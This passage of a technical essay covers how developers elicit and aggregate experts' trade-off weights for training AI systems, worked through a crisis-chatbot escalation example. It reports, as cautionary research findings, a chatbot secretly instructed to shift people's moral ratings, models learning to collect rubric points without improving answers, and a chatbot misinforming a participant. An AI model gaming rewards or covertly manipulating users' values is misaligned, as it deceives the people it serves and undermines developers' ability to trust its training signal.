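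They also claim that the process often brings "expert" values to the top, based on one value in the abortion scenario. In 60 chats, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These chats produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the chats, or about 13. As more votes came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is interesting, but one example doesn't justify "often". It would be stronger evidence if values from people without that experience had not risen in the same way.

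It is also doubtful whether the participants' answers were considered. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. In an interview they published, a participant approved a card about helping users follow their religion, but only for use with fellow Christians. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the researchers were building a shared target for training models. She was misinformed about what she was approving, so her answer fails the check for adequate information.

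Chatbots can also shift moral judgments without people noticing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss examples of wrongdoing with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. On a nine-point scale of immorality, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Both changes remained two weeks later, and participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that this drift doesn't explain the result. The moral graph interviewer had no instructions to persuade anyone, but developers who interview judges by chatbot should still check for such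 shifts.

Klingefjord and colleagues had not tested a model trained on a moral graph when they published. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord planned to train one within four to six months and have crowd workers evaluate it. The grant is now complete, but its final report contains no results. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) includes the method in a developing line of research on richer models of value, but nobody seems to have published a test of a model trained this way. Even if a test succeeded, the crisis chatbot's developers couldn't get *r* from a moral graph, because it ranks values but contains no trade-off weights.

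## How a trade-off is drawn out of one judge

A judge can know what she prefers without being able to put a number on the trade-off. The developers can ask her for a number anyway, or they can ask easier questions and calculate it from her answers. Every method can get the number wrong, sometimes by enough to change what the chatbot does.

### Asking for weights directly

The simplest method is to give the judge a list of criteria and ask how important each one is. She rates them or divides 100 points among them, and the developers scale her answers to add up to one. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) asked thesis supervisors to weight 35 criteria and compared their answers with the default weights in an automated assessment system.

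"Important" has no definite meaning until the judge knows how much each criterion can vary. Suppose she rates missed crises at 90 and needless escalations at 10. The ratio, 9, looks like *r*, but she hasn't said how many needless escalations she would accept to catch one more crisis. If one chatbot missed one more crisis a day than another but made 500 fewer needless escalations, she might well choose it.

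A list of criteria can also count the same thing several times. In Yang and colleagues' example about longer hours, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but a less informative answer scores higher under equal weights because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. In *MBABench-2.0*, finance experts limited this problem by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the total, and they placed each criterion within a category at one of four levels of importance. Adding a formatting criterion therefore takes weight only from the other criteria in its category.

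### Swing weighting

Decision analysts often use *swing weighting* instead, which asks how much a particular improvement is worth:

1. The developers describe the worst and best realistic level of each criterion.
2. The judge imagines a system at the worst level on all of them, and picks the one she would most like to move from worst to best. That move, or swing, gets 100 points.
3. She rates the other swings against it, so one that is half as valuable gets 50.
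4. The developers divide the points for each swing by its size, which gives the value of one unit.

Here is how a judge of the crisis chatbot might answer.

| Criterion | Worst | Best | Points for the swing | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed crises a day | 30 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| Needless escalations a day | 400 | 100 | 75 | 0.25 |
| Minutes' wait for a responder | 20 | 5 | 30 | 2 |

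Her answers imply that *r* = 5/0.25 = 20 and that she would accept eight more needless escalations a day to shorten the wait by a minute.

This calculation treats every unit in a swing as equally valuable. If each needless escalation does more harm when there are many, the developers should ask about each half of the range separately. The criteria can also overlap. Needless escalations lengthen the wait, so the judge may count the same harm twice. She also has to put numbers on things she has never measured. If she had said 50 points instead of 75, *r* would have been 30, and few people could be sure which answer was right.

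### Fitting weights to choices

Many people find it easier to choose between two options than to put a number on either. As with a reward model, the developers can show a judge pairs of replies and fit a model to her choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option *i* a strength *θᵢ*, such that

probability that she prefers A to B = exp(*θ*_A) / (exp(*θ*_A) + exp(*θ*_B)).

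Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*θ*_A) gives the formula for reward models again, with strengths in place of rewards. To get trade-off weights, the developers write each strength as a weighted sum of the reply's features and compute the weights that make the judge's choices most probable.

Suppose they describe each reply by its warmth on a ten-point scale, with weight *w*₁, and by whether it names a crisis service, with weight *w*₂. When the reply that names the service is two points less warm, she picks it 73% of the time. As before, 73% means a difference of 1, so *w*₂ − 2*w*₁ = 1. When it is four points less warm, she picks it half the time, so *w*₂ − 4*w*₁ = 0. Solving these gives *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 2, so naming the service is worth four points of warmth to her.

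The ratio of the weights is more meaningful than their size. A judge with the same priorities but more consistent choices would have larger weights in the same ratio. If a judge never wavered, the fitted weights would grow towards infinity, and her choices would only set limits on the ratio.

The features also have to vary independently across the pairs. If every warm reply leaves out the crisis service, the developers can't tell whether the judge dislikes warmth or wants the service named. If the replies that name the service are also longer, some of the weight on naming it may come from a preference for length.

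### Metric elicitation

For yes-or-no decisions, *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to choose which pairs of classifiers to show a judge so that a few choices are enough to find her trade-off. A *classifier* here is a rule for deciding which conversations to escalate, and a *metric* is a formula for scoring classifiers. The judge sees how many errors of each kind the two classifiers make and says which she would rather use.

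Suppose that, on the same 1,000 conversations, classifier A misses 10 crises and makes 180 needless escalations, while B misses 20 and makes 80. Choosing A means accepting 100 more needless escalations to catch 10 more crises, so a judge who chooses A has *r* above 10, and one who chooses B has *r* below 10. With well-chosen pairs, each choice rules out many values of *r*.

Hiranandani and colleagues assume that the judge scores classifiers by a *linear metric*:

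score = *m*₁ × TP + *m*₀ × TN

TP is the share of all conversations that are crises and are escalated, and TN is the share that are not crises and are not escalated. The weight *m*₁ is the value of catching a crisis instead of missing it, and *m*₀ is the value of avoiding a needless escalation, so *r* = *m*₁/*m*₀. Doubling both weights changes none of her choices, so the developers can treat the pair as an arrow of length one, with *m*₁ = cos *θ* and *m*₀ = sin *θ*, and look for the angle *θ* between 0° and 90°. The two errors are equally bad at 45°, and *r* grows without limit as *θ* approaches 0°.

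The geometry is easiest to see on a graph with TP along the bottom and TN up the side. Each classifier is a point, and the achievable points fill a region whose upper right edge bulges outwards. Moving along this edge means changing the threshold for escalation. All points that the judge scores equally lie on a straight line at right angles to her arrow. If the developers slide that line outwards as far as it will go, it touches the region at a single point, which is her favourite classifier. Each angle has a different favourite, so finding her favourite is enough to find her angle. Her score also rises steadily along the edge up to the favourite and falls steadily after it, so the developers can search by halving:

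1. Divide the current range of angles into four equal parts, which gives five angles, and work out the best classifier for each.
2. Ask the judge to compare each classifier with the next one along, which takes four comparisons.
3. Keep the half of the range that must contain her favourite, and start again.

One judge in the previous section settled on *r* = 12, an angle of about 4.8°. For simplicity, we assume that she always prefers the classifier whose angle is closer to her own.

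| Halvings | Comparisons so far | Angles still possible | *r* still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0° to 45° | above 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0° to 22.5° | above 2.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 0° to 11.3° | above 5.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8° to 8.4° | 6.7 to 20.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.8° to 5.6° | 10.2 to 20.4 |
| 6 | 24 | 4.2° to 5.6° | 10.2 to 13.6 |
| 7 | 28 | 4.6° to 5.3° | 10.8 to 12.5 |

Seven halvings shrink the range from 90° to 0.7° and take 28 comparisons. A perfectly consistent judge would need at most two per halving, because the middle classifier and its two neighbours are enough to find the right half. The other comparisons can show that a judge is inconsistent.

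A narrow range of angles doesn't always mean a narrow range of *r*. For a judge with *r* = 40, the same seven halvings would leave *r* anywhere from about 33 to 54. The last few comparisons are also between classifiers that make almost the same errors, so the judge may be guessing. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that wrong answers on such close pairs cause only a limited error in the weights, but further halvings can't remove it.

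In tests on simulated judges, whose weights were known, the method recovered all 28 sets of weights to within 0.11 radians (about 6°) on a dataset of 19,020 cases. With a tolerance of 0.02 radians (about 1.1°), it often failed on both this dataset and a smaller one, because a limited number of cases leaves gaps between the achievable classifiers. The 0.7° in the worked example is therefore finer than developers should expect from a dataset of that size.

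*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to try the method on people. Ten participants compared pairs of systems for diagnosing breast cancer, shown as flow charts and bar charts of what would happen to 100 patients. The search stopped when it had narrowed the threshold to within 5 percentage points, which takes five halvings and 20 comparisons. Participants then compared 15 more pairs, chosen at random. For nine of the ten participants, the fitted metric predicted more than 85% of these later choices.

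The ten metrics correspond to ratios from about 1.8 to 31, and six of them are between 6 and 7. The two highest ratios are imprecise, because the search would have ended in the same place for anyone whose ratio was between about 20 and 63. Only two participants reported any knowledge of healthcare, so these are not expert judgments. Ali and colleagues also had no baseline, and a crude rule such as "prefer the system that misses fewer cancers" might have predicted many of the same choices. Their interviews are probably the most useful part. All the participants knew which error they considered worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse, and they agreed that comparing systems was easier.

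A developer may also care about money or speed. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by running a separate search for each extra feature, to find its weight relative to accuracy on one class of cases. This took 120 comparisons with two classes and two extra features, and 200 with three of each. At a minute per comparison, the 200 would take a judge over three hours.

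The weights were accurate, but the judges were again simulated, and Bhateja and colleagues chose the curve for how much accuracy is lost to each feature, which real developers would have to measure. The method also requires that more of a feature is always better or always worse. As they point out, this rules out the length of a chatbot's reply. A longer reply may be clearer up to a point and tedious after it.

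### What a HealthBench point is worth

Metric elicitation can't score a paragraph of advice, so developers often use rubric points for that. One of the best-known examples is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave every criterion a whole number of points from −10 to +10, excluding zero, to show how much it mattered. A language model grades the answers, and the score for a conversation is

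(points for all the criteria that the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points available),

where an answer "meets" a criterion with negative points by doing the bad thing it describes. The overall score is the average over conversations, each of which counts equally.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for Synduct, a company that makes a medical assistant, describe one of the assistant's failures in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. A user asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding. A response earns 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and loses 10 for never doing so. It earns 7 points for recommending fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant recommended fluids but left out the dose and the call for help, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25, or −12%. Opening with the call for help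 would have raised this to 68%. In this conversation, then, an early call for help adds 20 points compared with never mentioning it, two and a half times as much as the dose adds.

A point doesn't have the same value in every conversation. Another of their examples has only two criteria, worth 5 points each, so each is worth half the score, while the 7 points for fluids are worth 28%. A physician who chose 7 to mean "more important than a 5" was comparing criteria within one conversation. If developers use the conversation scores as rewards, the system gains more from meeting one of these 5-point criteria than from meeting the 7-point one.

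How negative scores are handled also matters. Ravichandran and colleagues raise them to zero, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) leaves a conversation's score negative. If training used a floor at zero, an answer already scoring zero could get worse without its score falling.

*GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another, and that its standards may differ from item to item. GAPS generates its own rubrics automatically from medical guidelines. The complaint about missing reasons is fair, but a guideline can establish that fluids help without establishing how bad it is to leave them out.

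Even when experts set the weights, small successes can outweigh a serious failure. Akyürek and colleagues told their legal and financial experts to give 8 to 10 points to essential criteria, without which an answer would fail, and 1 to 3 points to optional extras. But three extras at 3 points each outweigh an essential criterion at 8. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* proposes measuring this by the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. If that criterion has 10 points and the rest have 40, an answer that meets all the others keeps 80%. A judge who really considers the criterion essential would probably reject that result, and the developers could then cap the score of any answer that fails it.

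Experts may also provide only some of the examples that a system learns from. For *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a medical model, clinicians chose criteria from a list written by language models and weighted them from −10 to +10. Language models then expanded these examples into a larger set. The trained system therefore reflects the clinicians' trade-offs only as accurately as the language models reproduced them.

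### Scoring or comparing

Developers can have experts judge written work by scoring it against a rubric or by picking the better of two pieces. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Two of the paper's authors work for Harvey and Snorkel AI, which supplied the tasks and most of the lawyers.

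The researchers asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) so they could check the lawyers' judgments against the intended levels. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level or compared the three in pairs, never both. Other legal experts had already written the rubrics, so the study tests how well lawyers apply a rubric, not how well they set its points.

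Individual comparisons favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score. After pooling the lawyers' judgments for each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The pooled figures are weak evidence about any one lawyer, because many judgments that are only slightly better than chance can add up to a reliable ranking.

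The rubrics did badly partly because most criteria didn't distinguish the levels, so better rubrics might have done better. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the results were ties.

The comparisons are also in serious doubt because the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs, and the lawyers may simply have preferred longer answers. To test this, the researchers had 12 of them judge 300 pairs again, with the weaker answer rewritten to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's share of wins in these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of its original advantage over chance was associated with length.

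That doesn't prove bias, because longer legal work may contain more useful analysis, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers in other ways. But a developer who trained a model on the original choices could easily teach it to write longer answers instead of better ones. Rubrics have a similar problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models that learn to collect rubric points without improving their answers, though developers can at least see which criterion earned the points.

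For the crisis chatbot, a reasonable plan is to use comparisons to find out what the judge prefers and a rubric to find out why. If she keeps choosing replies that score badly on the rubric, either its points are wrong or it leaves out something she is responding to.

### Checking one judge's answers

Whatever method they use, the developers should repeat some questions in the same session with the two options swapped. Some changed answers are normal. If the Bradley-Terry model gives a judge a 73% chance of choosing a reply, she will give the same answer twice only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), compared with about 90% if the chance is 95%. The developers should therefore worry about changed answers on easy pairs, where the model strongly favors one reply. If a judge keeps choosing the reply on the left, she probably isn't reading the replies.

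The developers should also look for cycles, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of strengths fits all three choices, and the Bradley-Terry model treats such cycles as noise. A judge who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so one or two in a long session mean little.

A rule that looks sensible can produce frequent cycles. Suppose the judge chooses whichever reply is better on at least two of three criteria, and three replies rank as follows.

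| Reply | Warmth | Useful detail | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Suppose a judge compares replies on warmth, detail and brevity, and prefers whichever reply is better on two of the three. She picks B over A for detail and brevity, C over B for warmth and brevity, and A over C for warmth and detail. She has applied her rule correctly, but her choices form a cycle because the rule ignores how much better each reply is. The developers can show her the cycle and ask which choice she would change. If she wouldn't change any of them, a weighted sum does not describe her preferences.

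Metric elicitation has its own version of this check. A judge with a single favourite can't prefer both neighbours of a classifier to the classifier itself. The published procedure replaces such answers with a default, which keeps the search going but hides the inconsistency. Developers should count these answers too, although a small dataset can also cause them.

To check for framing effects, the developers could describe a classifier as catching 90 crises out of 100 in some questions and as missing 10 in others, then compare the resulting values of *r*. Several participants in Ali and colleagues' study wanted to see the share of cancers each system caught as well as the raw numbers, so both formats are worth trying.

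Finally, the developers should change the range of the options and check that the judge's points change with it. In the swing-weighting example, the judge gave 75 points for cutting needless escalations from 400 a day to 100. If the developers find they can only cut them to 250, the swing is half as big, so she should give it 37.5 points if each escalation is equally bad. If she says 75 again, perhaps because she thinks of needless escalations as three-quarters as important as missed crises, her implied *r* falls from 20 to 10 even though she hasn't changed her mind. The developers can then show her conversations with a crisis chance between 4.8% and 9.1%, which the chatbot would escalate at *r* = 20 but not at *r* = 10, and ask whether it should escalate them. If she can't decide, they should record her answer as 10 to 20.

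## How several judges' answers become one target

The five judges answered 2, 3, 5, 20 and 40, but the chatbot needs one threshold. If all five answers have passed the checks for a considered preference, the developers need an *aggregation rule*, which turns several judges' answers into one target.

### Five answers, one threshold

| Rule | Combined *r* | Escalate when the chance of a crisis exceeds |
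|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 14 | 6.7% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the five answers and take the fifth root) | 7.5 | 11.7% |
| Mean of the five thresholds | 5.1 | 16.4% |
| Median | 5 | 16.7% |
| Arithmetic mean of the inverse ratios | 4.5 | 18.1% |

The first and last rows use the same rule and the same opinions. For the last row, the developers ask how bad a needless escalation is as a fraction of how bad a missed crisis is. The judges answer 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/20 and 1/40, which average 0.22, so a missed crisis counts as 4.5 times as bad as a needless escalation. Changing the question this way makes the threshold almost three times as high as in the first row.

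The arithmetic mean depends on which harm is the unit. If every judge counts a needless escalation as one unit, the strictest judge counts a missed crisis as 40 units and the most lenient counts it as two, so the strict judges influence the mean most. If a missed crisis is the unit, the lenient judges do. Averaging the thresholds gives a result in between, because each judge has the same total weight to split between the two harms.

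The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on his 1955 theorem. Under the theorem, a group's preference must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if that preference obeys the standard axioms for decisions under uncertainty and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and choosing a unit of harm amounts to choosing them. Developers who use the arithmetic mean assume that every judge considers a needless escalation equally bad, which is hard to defend.

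The geometric mean avoids this problem. It treats doubling *r* and halving it as changes of equal size, so the result is the same whichever harm is used as the unit. It makes most sense if the judges are trying to express roughly the same view and each is off by some factor. It fails if a judge insists that safety always comes first, because that judge's answer is infinite and makes the mean infinite too.

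The median uses only the order of the answers, and gives the same result as a majority vote on each conversation, because at least three of the five judges would escalate exactly when the chance of a crisis is above the middle threshold. The median also resists exaggeration. If the judge who said 40 says 400 instead, the arithmetic mean rises to 86 and the geometric mean to 11.9, but the median is still 5. But it also ignores sincere differences, and would be 5 even if the top two answers were 6 and 7. With an even number of judges, the usual practice is to average the middle two answers, so the result again depends on the units.

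In the earlier made-up day, only the arithmetic mean would make the chatbot escalate the 200 conversations with a 10% chance of a crisis.

For a single ratio the median is probably the safest default, but taking the median for each criterion in a rubric can reverse a preference that every judge shares. Suppose three judges each divide 100 points among four criteria. Each gives 40 to naming a crisis service and 60 to one other criterion, which is warmth for the first judge, detail for the second and brevity for the third. The medians are 40 for naming the service and zero for everything else. A reply that is warm, detailed and brief but doesn't name the service would get 60 points from every judge, while one that only names the service would get 40. Under the median rubric, the first reply gets zero and the second gets 40. Averaging the points avoids this, because a reply that scores higher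 with every judge also scores higher on average.

### Weighting judges by past accuracy

So far every judge has counted equally. On questions of fact, researchers can instead give more weight to the experts who have been most accurate. A well-known method is the *classical model*, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out in 1991 and which people have used in nuclear safety and volcanology. It works as follows:

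1. Each expert answers questions from their field whose answers the organisers know. For each one they give a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
2. The organisers score the experts' calibration. Over 20 questions, about 18 of the true values should fall between an expert's low and high figures, with about half of all the values on each side of the middle one.
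3. They also score how informative the answers are, since anyone can be right with a wide enough range.
4. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is too poor.

The developers could use this method to estimate how often a certain kind of call turns out to be a crisis. They can't use it for *r*, because questions of that kind have no known answers to score the judges against.

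Good forecasters should get more weight on how likely a crisis is, but nobody has shown that they are better at weighing a death against a frightening knock at the door. Reusing the weights from the factual questions for this trade-off therefore lacks support, and it can change the result considerably. If the judge who answered 40 is by far the best forecaster and gets half the weight, while the others get an eighth each, the arithmetic mean rises from 14 to about 24.

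Two other methods don't need known answers. The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index* compares how much an expert's answers vary across different cases with how much they vary when the same case is repeated. This can expose a careless judge, but one who applies a bad rule consistently would score very well. *Cultural consensus theory* estimates how well each person knows a group's shared beliefs from how much they agree with the others. Applied to *r*, it would give judges less weight for disagreeing with the others. Developers could reasonably use a consistency check to decide whether to drop a judge, but otherwise they have little basis for unequal weights.

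### Pooling choices in a reward model

Developers who train a reward model often put all the judges' choices between replies into one dataset and fit a single Bradley-Terry model to it, as if one person had made every choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a model fitted in this way ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda count is the share of judges who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies. The proof assumes that:

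- the developers have unlimited comparisons;
- they choose the pairs of replies uniformly at random;
- the model can give each reply any score, whatever it gives the others;
- the fit includes a penalty on large scores, which ensures that there is exactly one best set of scores.

If the penalty is small enough to ignore, each reply's average predicted win rate at the best fit equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the replies with the highest actual rates have the highest scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They also cover the case where some replies appear in more comparisons than others and therefore count for more in the average.

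Suppose the chatbot can respond to a worrying message by (A) handing the user to a responder at once, (B) asking about the user's safety and offering a crisis number, or (C) only giving the number. Three judges rank these A, B, C. The other two dislike sudden handovers and rank them B, C, A. Under Borda count, each judge gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, so A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins, even though three of the five judges prefer A to both B and C. As An and Du note, Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

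Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these preferences, with a negligible penalty, gives the following predictions.

| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The average win rates are right, at 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. But the model wrongly predicts that most judges prefer B to A, and training would push the chatbot towards B.

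B may still be the better choice, because no judge ranks it last and two judges rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness.

The result also depends on which other replies are in the comparison, which is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two, so including C changes the winner even though all five judges think C is worse than B. Adding a near-duplicate can also change the result. If the developers add a slightly clumsier paraphrase of A, which every judge ranks just below A, then A overtakes B and wins with 11 points, against 9 for B, 6 for the paraphrase and 4 for C.

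Language models often write the same answer in several ways, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives replies less weight when many similar ones are present. The developers must then choose how to measure similarity, and a different measure would give different rewards.

Small decisions about the data can matter as much. Many developers first reduce the judges' choices on each pair of replies to a single majority label, treating the minority's choices as noise. The fitted model then follows a different voting rule, *Copeland*, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. This step therefore changes what the chatbot will do, even if the programmer thinks of it as cleaning the data.

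Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three who favour A pretend to like B least, A gets 6 points, B gets 5 and C gets 4. A judge with strong views and some knowledge of the method could do this without anyone noticing.

Another problem is that a choice between two replies doesn't record how much the difference matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthier families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gain a little convenience, and some poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the judges' average utility from pairwise choices alone. The ranking learned from those choices does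 match the average if the judges' differences are random noise that affects every reply alike.

They then tested the effects of pooling on a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then gave the models pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%, a compromise nobody had chosen.

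Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models to estimate a range of scores for each reply. When they compared replies by the bottom of that range, the better of two versions scored the harmful reply higher only 13.4% of the time, and it identified helpful replies nearly as well as the standard pooled model (66.2% against 68.2%). Using the bottom of the range seems sensible for avoiding harm, but it also lets a minority's objection outweigh a strong majority preference.

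### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

Researchers in *social choice theory*, which studies how to combine people's preferences, judge voting rules by conditions called *axioms*. One of the weakest is *unanimity*, also called Pareto optimality, which requires that if every judge prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply scores higher. *Pairwise majority consistency* is more demanding. It requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule produces that ranking. Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second, since in the example the majority ranking is A, B, C and Borda count produces a different one.

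In practice, a reward model may contradict even a preference that all the judges share. It has to score replies that no judge has seen, so it calculates scores from features that replies share and can't set each score independently. Ge and others showed in 2024 that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting model can reverse a unanimous preference.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simple case that shows why. With numbers filled in, one judge values warmth ten times as much as brevity. Reply X is as warm as reply Y and one unit briefer. Reply Z is 0.01 units warmer than Y and 0.01 units less brief, so she slightly prefers Z to Y. The developers fit weights to her choices on all three pairs, with a cap on the weights' overall size. Almost all the weight goes to brevity, because X is so much briefer than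 the other two, and the model ranks Y above Z. With several judges, this can happen without a cap, because disagreement also keeps the weights small. When judges choose opposite ways on the same pair, a large difference in score would fit some of their choices very badly.

A difference of 0.01 can matter, since a wrong digit in a crisis line's phone number may also barely change a reply's features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network whose weights have a fixed limit. They prove that unanimity holds for weighted sums when the compared replies differ equally in every direction and by the same amount, which no real dataset would match exactly. Majority consistency can fail even under those conditions. These results show that failures are possible,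 but not how often they happen in the much larger models that companies train.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) score each reply with a weighted sum of features plus a separate correction, and find the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. This always works for replies that judges have ranked, but a new reply has no correction, so the deployed model has to use the weighted sum alone. Their second method therefore accepts larger corrections if they make the weighted sum violate fewer unanimous and majority preferences. On one real dataset, this method produced 16.12% fewer total violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

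Sometimes no ranking can agree with every majority. In the earlier table, ranking three replies on warmth, detail and brevity produced a cycle. Three judges with those rankings would produce the same cycle as a group, even though each judge is consistent. Nasipuri and colleagues drop enough majority preferences to break the cycle, but never a preference that all the judges share. Halpern and colleagues describe another solution, a *maximal lottery*, in which the system chooses at random among the replies in the cycle. The odds are set so that no other mixture of replies would win against this one more often than it loses.

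### One model for each judge

If developers fit a separate model to each judge, they can see who disagrees and choose the voting rule openly. An early example is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), which describes a year-long collaboration with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves the volunteers time, but the neediest people may live further away.

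Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built models of how they thought the charity should choose. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reports that the project produced models for 18 people, based on eight features such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since an organisation's last donation. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), co-written by some of the project's members, reports that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that the resulting models predicted people's choices with about 90% accuracy.

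For each donation, every person's model ranked the hundreds of possible recipients. The system combined these rankings by Borda count and recommended recipients to the staff. On past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Participants trusted the system and thought it fair. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people built their models may have influenced the views they expressed, so giving each person a separate model doesn't remove the problems of eliciting their views. *WeBuildAI* remains a template for newer proposals. For example, *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests combining models from many contributors in the same way, but doesn't test this.

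With separate models, the developers can also choose a rule that gives judges no reason to misreport. Wojtowicz and colleagues study two such rules. In the first, the judges' models vote on each decision separately. For the crisis chatbot, a majority vote gives the median threshold, 16.7%. In the second, *random dictatorship*, the system follows one judge chosen at random. At a 10% chance of a crisis, two of the five judges would escalate, so the chatbot would escalate 40% of the time. Two users in equal danger might therefore be treated differently by chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group can lose.

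Many developers now have a language model do the scoring, and it may change the weights unasked. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models score travel plans for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. They reworded each of 60 plans in 55 ways without changing its content. One model always gave identical text the same score, but its score for one plan rose from 3.5 to 5.5 when the plan covered the travellers in a different order.

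Zheng and colleagues then had that model estimate each traveller's satisfaction and choose how much weight to give each traveller. The weights changed with the wording. With eight travellers, these changes in weight typically moved a plan's score by 14% of the usual spread between differently worded versions, and sometimes by more than a third of that spread. They explained only 2% to 7% of the overall variation in scores, so most of the inconsistency had other causes.

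Zheng and colleagues therefore separated the two tasks. Their method sets the weights from the travellers' requests before anyone has proposed a plan, giving more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet. It then estimates each person's satisfaction separately. A model trained on the resulting scores got 7.07 for how well its plans served the group and 49.8 for fairness, compared with 6.50 and 46.4 for a model trained on a single overall score. But they didn't train a model with separate estimates and equal weights, so the gains may have come entirely from the better estimates. They also tested only travel planning.

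The separation is still a good idea for the crisis chatbot. A language model could estimate how well a reply satisfies each judge, and the developers could fix the judges' weights beforehand. Those weights could still be unfair. Giving more weight to people who are hard to satisfy may protect someone in a wheelchair, but it could also reward whoever makes the most demands.

### A target that no judge chose

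The arithmetic mean (14) and the geometric mean (7.5) both fall between 5 and 20, where no judge's answer lies. Each judge tested her ratio against cases and can explain it, but nobody has done this for 14. A critic could fairly ask why the chatbot should follow a view that no judge holds.

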